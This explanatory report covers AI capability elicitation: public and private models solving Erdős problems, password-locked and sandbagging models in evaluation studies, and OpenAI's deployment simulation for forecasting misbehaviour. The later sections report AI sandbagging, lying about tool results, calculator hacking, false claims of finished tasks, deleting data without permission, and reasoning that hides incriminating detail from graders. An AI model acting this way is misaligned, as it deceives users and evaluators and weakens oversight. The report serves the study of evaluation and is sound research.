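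Users then made the same mistake. In December Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had left college, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in 1977.

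### Problem 728

Their next claim, about Problem 728, held up. The problem is to determine how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. For example, 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!, and 7 + 5 exceeds 10 by 2.

Barreto posted a proof on 4 January 2026, a little over three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. But the website's wording was vague, and forum members decided that the proof covered only one reading of the problem. Once they had agreed on what Erdős probably meant, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The reply was that it could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January.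 This proof shows that the excess can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

People chose the problem, decided how to interpret it and asked for a second attempt, but by Barreto's account nobody supplied a mathematical idea. Another forum member, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched the literature and found none for this one. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, accepted that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", but noted that similar results by similar methods already existed. Carl Pomerance, who had published one of them, soon obtained much the same result by extending his own argument.

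When two AI tools produce a proof together, it can be hard to tell how much credit each deserves. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes another proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalised. The mathematicians noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after the Lean version was finished. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked, so someone who tested ChatGPT alone would have recorded a failure.

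### Problem 1196

Price's best-known result, on Problem 1196, came on 13 April 2026, between five and six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős and two colleagues considered the sum of 1/(n log n) over every number n in such a set. They conjectured that the amount by which this sum can exceed 1 shrinks towards zero as the smallest number in the set grows.

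Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics and didn't know the problem's history. He entered one prompt, and the model produced a proof in about 80 minutes. But by his own account, problem 851 had taken more than 20 follow-up prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

Price couldn't judge the proof himself, so he sent it to Barreto, who alerted experts. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried and failed to prove the conjecture, called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman, Tao, Price, Barreto and four others then wrote a joint paper, which Tao announced on his blog, What's new, in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). The problem's page on Bloom's website, *Erdős Problem #1196*, now records a proof verified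 in Lean.

Price's ignorance may have helped. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that these were a slight wrong turn. Lichtman wrote on the forum that he had periodically asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about a way to extend his earlier method, with mixed results. People at both companies had therefore heard about this line of research from an expert who already had an approach in mind, whereas Price apparently gave the model only the problem.

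Tao also warned that the proof might have been a lucky success among thousands of mostly unreported attempts on Erdős problems. He suggested that someone repeat the experiment and report the failures too. Arb Research, a research consultancy, sent him ten new runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on problem 1196, in which the model was told not to search the internet. Eight runs produced claimed proofs, but Tao had read them only quickly, so eight in ten is not a verified success rate. One of the other two runs stopped after about two minutes, possibly because of a fault.

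If the true rate is close to that, Price wasn't especially lucky. GPT-5.4 Pro could probably have solved the problem on the day of its release, and an OpenAI employee who tried it on the problem would probably have discovered this within an afternoon. There is no public evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI tried.

### The laboratories catch up

Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups were working on the same list. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions graded by DeepMind were "meaningfully correct". A company that tries hundreds of problems at once needs experts to read the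 answers, while users could share that work across a forum. In May another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each.

By February, OpenAI appeared to have a better model than its customers did. Mathematicians had set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems from their own work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that it probably solved at least five, while public models solved two. OpenAI had experts review the answers and ask the model to expand on some of them, so part of the difference may have come from the experts' help.

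On 20 May OpenAI announced a much bigger result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with more pairs. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the disproof while the company was evaluating it. Much like Barreto and Price, OpenAI had run a new model through a collection of Erdős problems, but Barreto and Price couldn't use this model.

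The ten advances in that announcement, published on 1 August, came from an internal version of Astra and included solutions to three more Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten, with no unproven steps. These proofs make logical errors very unlikely, but they don't show how original the results are. Scientific American quotes a mathematician who complained that OpenAI's press release left out two recent papers on one of the problems.

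One of the ten problems allows a rough comparison with a skilled user of a public model. Henry Yuen of Columbia University had solved half of it in 2016. According to the newsletter Generative AI, he tried the public GPT-5.5 on it about a month before the announcement and made no progress. Astra then solved it. Yuen knew the problem well, so his failure probably had more to do with the model than with his prompts, though he may have used much less computation than OpenAI did.

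Anthropic, like OpenAI, has such a model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude made a major improvement on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### What $300 buys, and what $220,000 buys

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many attempts these results took. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath Erdős, a test with a fixed number of attempts. Bloom chose 68 open problems for it that he considered both important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Only a complete Lean proof or disproof counted.

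A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent setups, and its total rose to five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
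| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped each of those attempts early. On problem 548, the limit was only $63 too low. A tester with a fixed budget can therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability it was about to show. But Epoch's 172 attempts on the other problems all failed, so a larger budget doesn't guarantee success. Epoch also changed the setup along with the budget, so it can't tell how much of the gain came from spending alone.

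Most of the expense went on finding out which problems Astra could solve. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, of which the successful ones cost less than $5,500. Someone who knew which five problems to pick could, with luck, have solved them for about $1,600. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's own estimate that the tokens needed to find the ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a note on the announcement, takes this as the cost of each problem and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many others it had tried without success. Whether the $2,000 covers one problem or all ten, the search may have cost far more than the solutions.

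This makes a broad search expensive for a developer, even when each discovery costs little. Users can split the cost, each trying a few problems on a subscription they already pay for. But they also waste effort, because two people may fail on the same problem without knowing about each other's attempts.

Epoch's scores probably also underestimate what Astra can do in ordinary mathematical prose. The May disproof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, largely because it had to prove a deep result that the 18 pages could cite. A model could have a correct proof for a problem on the list and still run out of money before it finished writing it in Lean.

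### When the best model is private

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that OpenAI's release had settled many of them at once. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. Human experts can hardly have examined all 722 as closely as nine experts examined the one in May.

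Users were therefore ahead in public for about four months, from January to May 2026, and the laboratories have had the most important results since. Even that lead is uncertain, because the companies may have had unpublished solutions. It was also only a lead in solving particular problems. OpenAI's staff were already interested in whether their models could do original mathematics, so Barreto's proof can't have given them the idea.

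Outsiders can discover what a private model can do only once they get access to it. Epoch, an early-access user of Astra, obtained five solutions to problems that were open in August, after OpenAI had announced its own selection of Astra's results. OpenAI may have already had some of those five solutions without publishing them. If it had none, a small outside team with a few hundred thousand dollars found them before a company that had been testing the same model for at least a month.

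## Experiments that test whether evaluators find a hidden capability

People normally discover an elicitation gap only when someone later gets better results from the same model. To avoid waiting for that, researchers have built models with deliberately hidden skills. They know how well such a model performs when the skill is available, so they can measure how much of that performance a tester recovers.

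### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. To make one, the researchers collected answers from a strong model and a weak model to the same kind of problem. They then trained the strong model to give its own answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate the weak model's answers otherwise. In the coding experiment, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one, Pythia-1B, had about 1 billion. Without the password, the locked model wrote code about as bad as Pythia's.

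A tester then tries to recover the skill without the password. Suppose a locked model solves 20% of problems without the password and 80% with it. A tester who gets it to solve 65% without the password has recovered 45 of the 60 missing percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on coding, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned the models on correct solutions. On tasks that call for long answers, a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, although a large gap remained on the error-explanation task even with many more. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred solutions, probably because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. Fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

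The quality of the solutions also mattered. When the researchers used solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues thought their result weakened the conclusions one could draw from that test.

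The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which suits testers who can't write a good answer but can recognise one. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the coding and error-finding skill. It did worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B solved so few problems that there were few correct answers to reward.

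### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts could unlock their models, which Greenblatt and colleagues had not done. In *The Elicitation Game*, they compared prompting with fine-tuning and with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it processes text. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered hidden coding ability. Steering failed, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

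Fine-tuning has an advantage over prompting because it changes the weights that contain the lock. Training a model with a password lock teaches it to answer badly unless the prompt contains the password, whatever else the prompt says, so a tester who relies on prompts has to find wording that the lock doesn't cover. Greenblatt's multiple-choice models, for instance, learned to answer badly without the password even when the prompt included a correctly solved example. Redwood Research adds that a model can probably learn a rule as simple as "don't underperform" from very few examples.

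Newer results are less favourable to fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues retested models from *The Elicitation Game* in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Some models had only a password lock, while others also had circuit-breaking, further training that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. The table shows the accuracy each method achieved without the password.

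| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first words of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
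| Adjusting selected components | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. They looked for components whose activity becomes less coordinated when a model underperforms and trained adjustments to only those components.

On the models with only a password lock, five examples in the prompt easily beat both kinds of fine-tuning, possibly because the fine-tuning data was poor. The fine-tuning demonstrations apparently came from a general-knowledge test, whereas the hidden skill was knowledge relevant to weapons, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on a subject the lock doesn't cover does little. There also seem to have been few demonstrations, and multiple-choice questions need many.

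Including examples in the prompt doesn't reliably reveal a hidden capability either. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform and then tried to elicit correct answers. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. A tester with time for only one method could easily choose the wrong one.

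Le and colleagues returned to steering. They compared a locked model's internal activity with and without the password, then set the parts that differed to the values they take with the password. Earlier attempts had only pushed the activity in the right direction by a fixed amount. Without changing any weights, the new method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning.

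However, the method needs a few examples of the model performing at full strength, and the researchers got them by using the password, which a tester wouldn't have. When Le and colleagues built the reference without the password, recovery in one test was about 28%, compared with about 90% with it. The method could still help someone who has got a model to perform fully on school science and wants to check it for dangerous biology, since an adjustment learned on one subject also worked on the other.

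### A blind test

The testers in these experiments knew what each model was hiding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), they did not. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Researchers at UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. The other team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

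One of the two, Cedar, imitated a model about a ninth of its size on most tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, the hacking puzzles that Palisade had re-tested in 2024. Oak's password was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools, which restored its full performance; with the usual four spaces, it performed badly. To confuse the testers, the first team gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

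The testers first had 160 hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one they would deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they got two right, including Cedar, but became less sure about Oak.

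Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, though the testers didn't have time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles. Fine-tuning sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is still the better estimate.

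The exercise used few models and one team of testers, so it can't give a general success rate. The testers also faced colleagues who were trying to mislead them. But the time limit was realistic, since the first phase was about a week's work for four people and the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a week. A hidden skill can go undetected for that long even when the testers could use a method that would reveal it.

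### Locks and undiscovered skills

In most of these experiments, the tester already knows which skill to look for. Kelsey Piper discovered that Claude could identify her writing mainly because she thought to ask, and no password experiment measures whether a tester would think to ask. Even in the blind test, the testers received a list of five tests and knew that any hidden skill would show up on one of them.

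A locked model has also practised the hidden skill, because the researchers trained it to give good answers with the password. Those answers may therefore be unusually easy to bring back. Some locks also don't depend strictly on the right password. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a method that inserts a model's stored record of a password into its processing of a question. With this method, a wrong password in the same format recovered the skill as fully as the right one. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly improved performance on two of their four tasks.

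A small experiment with simple functions tested whether locks are fragile because researchers usually add them late in training. Models trained to be locked from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which is still a small number.

In other ways, a locked skill is harder to elicit than GPT-3's multiplication was, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to multiply badly. But fine-tuning GPT-3 on sums with immediate answers might have missed the skill entirely, since the model needed to write out the steps. The experiments therefore give good reason to use fine-tuning against deliberate or trained-in underperformance, but they provide much less evidence about skills that appear only with an untried tool or way of working.

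### How large is the gap in ordinary models?

Two older studies tried to measure how much elicitation improves models without a hidden skill. Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different tasks, so they converted each improvement into training compute. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C, and reaching the same score without the technique would take compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

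Google, for example, trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters. With chain-of-thought prompting, the smaller version did better on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K than the larger one did without it. The prompting therefore helped at least as much as multiplying training compute by about 9 (540 divided by 62). It required no further training, though generating the answers could take up to ten times as much compute.

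Such a figure holds only for a particular test and generation of models. One model fine-tuned to use several tools showed a gain of more than 20 on factual questions but none on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting produced smaller gains on newer models than on PaLM. The measure also doesn't work when the unaided model can't do a task at all, so it leaves out the most striking effects of scaffolds.

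In METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, post-training by OpenAI, the developer, added about 25 percentage points, while work by METR, an outside group, added 8. OpenAI's contribution was comparable to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

That comparison probably makes OpenAI's post-training look slightly more effective than it was. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, and thought better prompts would have raised that version's 5% success rate. A tester interested in dangerous skills might gain more than 8 points, because OpenAI had probably put less effort into improving those skills. Allowing more tokens per attempt would have helped little with the same scaffolds, since success rates had levelled off before the limit of 500,000 tokens.

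METR (2026) later tested whether developers also build better scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own general-purpose scaffolds and in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' products did no better than METR's scaffolds on its measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. On tasks of this kind, the developers' advantage seems to come more from training than from scaffolds, although the ARC-AGI-3 games showed that a developer's settings can matter a great deal.

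### When can a test set an upper limit?

Before releasing a model, a developer wants assurance that no user will get much more out of it than its testers did, which the typical gain from a technique doesn't provide. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the testers as stand-ins for the users. The testers' best result sets an upper limit on what users can do if the testers are at least as able as the users and the model, tools and available methods don't change afterwards.

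Redwood gives the example of using 100 full-time contractors to stand in for terrorists working alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. In four weeks they would put in about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. If they can't get the model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist with the same model and methods is unlikely to succeed.

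This argument depends on how rare such people are. It is much weaker when the question is whether any user at all will discover a skill, because the testers then have to match the luckiest and best-informed of perhaps a million users, even if each user works alone. A hundred contractors might never have tried the Erdős problem that Liam Price solved with one prompt.

Lone users also learn from each other. Someone who would not have invented chain-of-thought prompting could copy it from a forum in 2020, so an estimated limit on what a person can get a model to do may be correct at release and wrong a year later. Redwood proposes repeating the tests as methods improve, since testers can read the same publications. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict it after a worrying result, but if the weights are open, a new test can only serve as a warning.

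Redwood accepts that testers probably can't match a whole community of users. Repeated tests help with methods that people publish, but they miss methods that a group keeps private, as companies that sell hacking agents may do. Users can also get ahead between tests.

A common reply is that testers can make up for their small numbers if the developer gives them advantages that users lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model, a version without refusals, and a budget for far more computation than a user would pay for. The blind test supports this, since one demonstration revealed Cedar's full performance after 160 hours of other methods had failed to. OpenAI reportedly gave experts a version without refusals for its early biology tests. But evaluators seldom get a large advantage over users.

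Even evaluators with generous access may miss a capability. Fine-tuning on human solutions teaches a model to work as people do, and Redwood points out that a model may do better with a strategy no person would demonstrate. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Redwood also suggests that a model might recognise the owner of an anonymous Twitter account by its style, and that a tester in a hurry would be unlikely to notice. Piper's experience with Claude makes that example look realistic.

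Testing with one kind of advantage also can't replace testing with another. A fine-tuned model without tools may do worse than an ordinary model in a good scaffold, so its score isn't an upper limit on what the ordinary model can do. Because some uncertainty will remain, METR and Davidson and colleagues both recommend a safety margin, which means taking precautions before the measured capability reaches the level considered dangerous.

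### Outsiders who underestimate models

Outside researchers can also miss capabilities, often because they test a model that is no longer among the best. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 academic papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

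The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best available one. That is about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. But few papers say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who state their dates may be more careful in general, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap.

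These figures measure which model the researchers chose, not how well they elicited its capabilities. Poor elicitation is harder to detect because many papers leave out the settings. Of the full papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% report whether reasoning was on. About half of all abstracts still state conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model or better settings.

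Such papers can make an ordinary result look like a discovery. Suppose a paper reports that language models fail at a certain diagnosis, but it tested a small model that is now two years old. A doctor who reads it and then gets the right diagnosis from a current model with reasoning switched on may believe she has found something the developer missed, even though the developer measured the skill months ago.

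## OpenAI's simulation of a release from past conversations

Evaluators usually have to guess what users will ask a new model, but a company with a popular chatbot has records of what people asked the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to use those records. They take old ChatGPT conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves.

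The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, measures misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned, not capability, so it can't show directly whether developers find skills before users do. But it gives the developer a large supply of real requests that no test designer wrote, which users would otherwise provide. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the technique could estimate any property of a model in use, though the company tested it only on misbehaviour.

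### How it works

OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations, removes identifying details, and has an unreleased model write a new reply in each. For example, suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare two mortgages and then asked which would cost less over ten years. OpenAI keeps the conversation through that second question, deletes the rest, and has GPT-5.4, still unreleased, write the next reply.

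An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. The team adds any it finds to its list and sets a grading instruction for each kind. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, uses those instructions to grade every simulated reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader grades real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates. A grader that overlooks half of all lies will probably do so both times, so the forecast can match the measured rate even if both are too low.

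Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content or conduct that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex.

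The main test was GPT-5.4, because the team made its forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the second set, but those forecasts came too late to inform the release.

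### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, the frequency of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which no model had produced in response to them, so that test could not show a change. The simulation's lead is much smaller when lesser changes are included, with 20 of 27 cases right against 16 for the difficult prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its summary without mentioning that it covers only large changes.

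The simulation did no better overall than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
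| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, because the rate tripled. But the simulation also forecast that made-up facts would fall by half, when in fact they became more common. The team had at first entered GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With that figure, the simulation was slightly more accurate than assuming no change.

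The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This favours the simulation, because large changes matter most. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't use the simulation only for those.

Across three releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so repeating the old rates would probably have given a high correlation too.

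### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their audit found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the real release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common. This one success in hindsight is weak evidence of how often the audit would find something rarer.

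Calculator hacking was also the simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, about 85% lower than GPT-5.2's, but the measured rate was 35.2, more than triple GPT-5.2's. In 700,000 conversations, roughly the number the team sampled after the release, the predicted rate would give about 12 cases and the measured rate about 246.

Such an error can arise because the simulated environment, including its tools, differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model different things. To separate the two causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Suppose the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations is 8, the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the real rate is 40. The first two figures come from the same simulated environment, so the change in prompts accounts for a factor of 1.25. The last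 two involve the same prompts, so the environment accounts for a factor of 4, and the forecast is five times too low overall. In other cases, the two errors can partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect copy of it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was their use of different software from ChatGPT's to generate replies, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a copy of the environment, but they can't collect real prompts for a model before anyone has used it.

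### Coding agents

A coding agent is harder to simulate because one session can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

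The second model could consult the original session, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time. The team then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The third model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

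Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. This is a serious limit when looking for new capabilities. If an agent tries an attack that no earlier agent tried, the model simulating the tools may have to invent the result, and an invented result can't show whether the attack would have worked. Commands that run in the copied code are better evidence because their results are real.

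### Public conversations

Outsiders without OpenAI's records can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues ran three GPT-5 models on 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

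Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat conversations also led GPT-5.1 to show calculator hacking, at about the rate seen in real use. But the prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the other kinds. WildChat conversations are short, and few involve anything like an agent's work.

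An outside evaluator would still need early access to the new model, and would usually have to grade replies without seeing the model's private reasoning. In the team's test, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance. Outsiders also can't check their forecasts after the release, because the real rates come from private conversations.

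### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in July, contains forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the company compared simulations of Sol and GPT-5.5, so that any fault in the environment that affects both models equally cancels out. It forecast that Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and make about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour.

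OpenAI had published similar estimates for GPT-5.5 but never properly checked them against the real rates, because by July it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. Skipping this check even once is a real loss, because without it the forecasts are just another test score.

The simulation of coding agents did better. In it, Sol took actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of Sol. However, some of the simulated sessions began with employees' work on a late version of Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on an older model's conversations.

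OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the grader relied on that reasoning, as it did for Sol, the fall may be partly because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

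### Could a simulation find a capability?

The method is attractive for finding capabilities because nobody has to think of the question, as Kelsey Piper had to with her drafts. A developer could replay a few hundred thousand requests and look for surprises. The WildChat result suggests that old requests can bring out new behaviour. People wrote them for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but replaying them revealed a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1, about 18 months after the last request.

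An old conversation also gives a model few signs that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of items from each group of ordinary tests. The lack of signs should make sandbagging less likely. The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentions being tested much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, thought this made its tests less useful.

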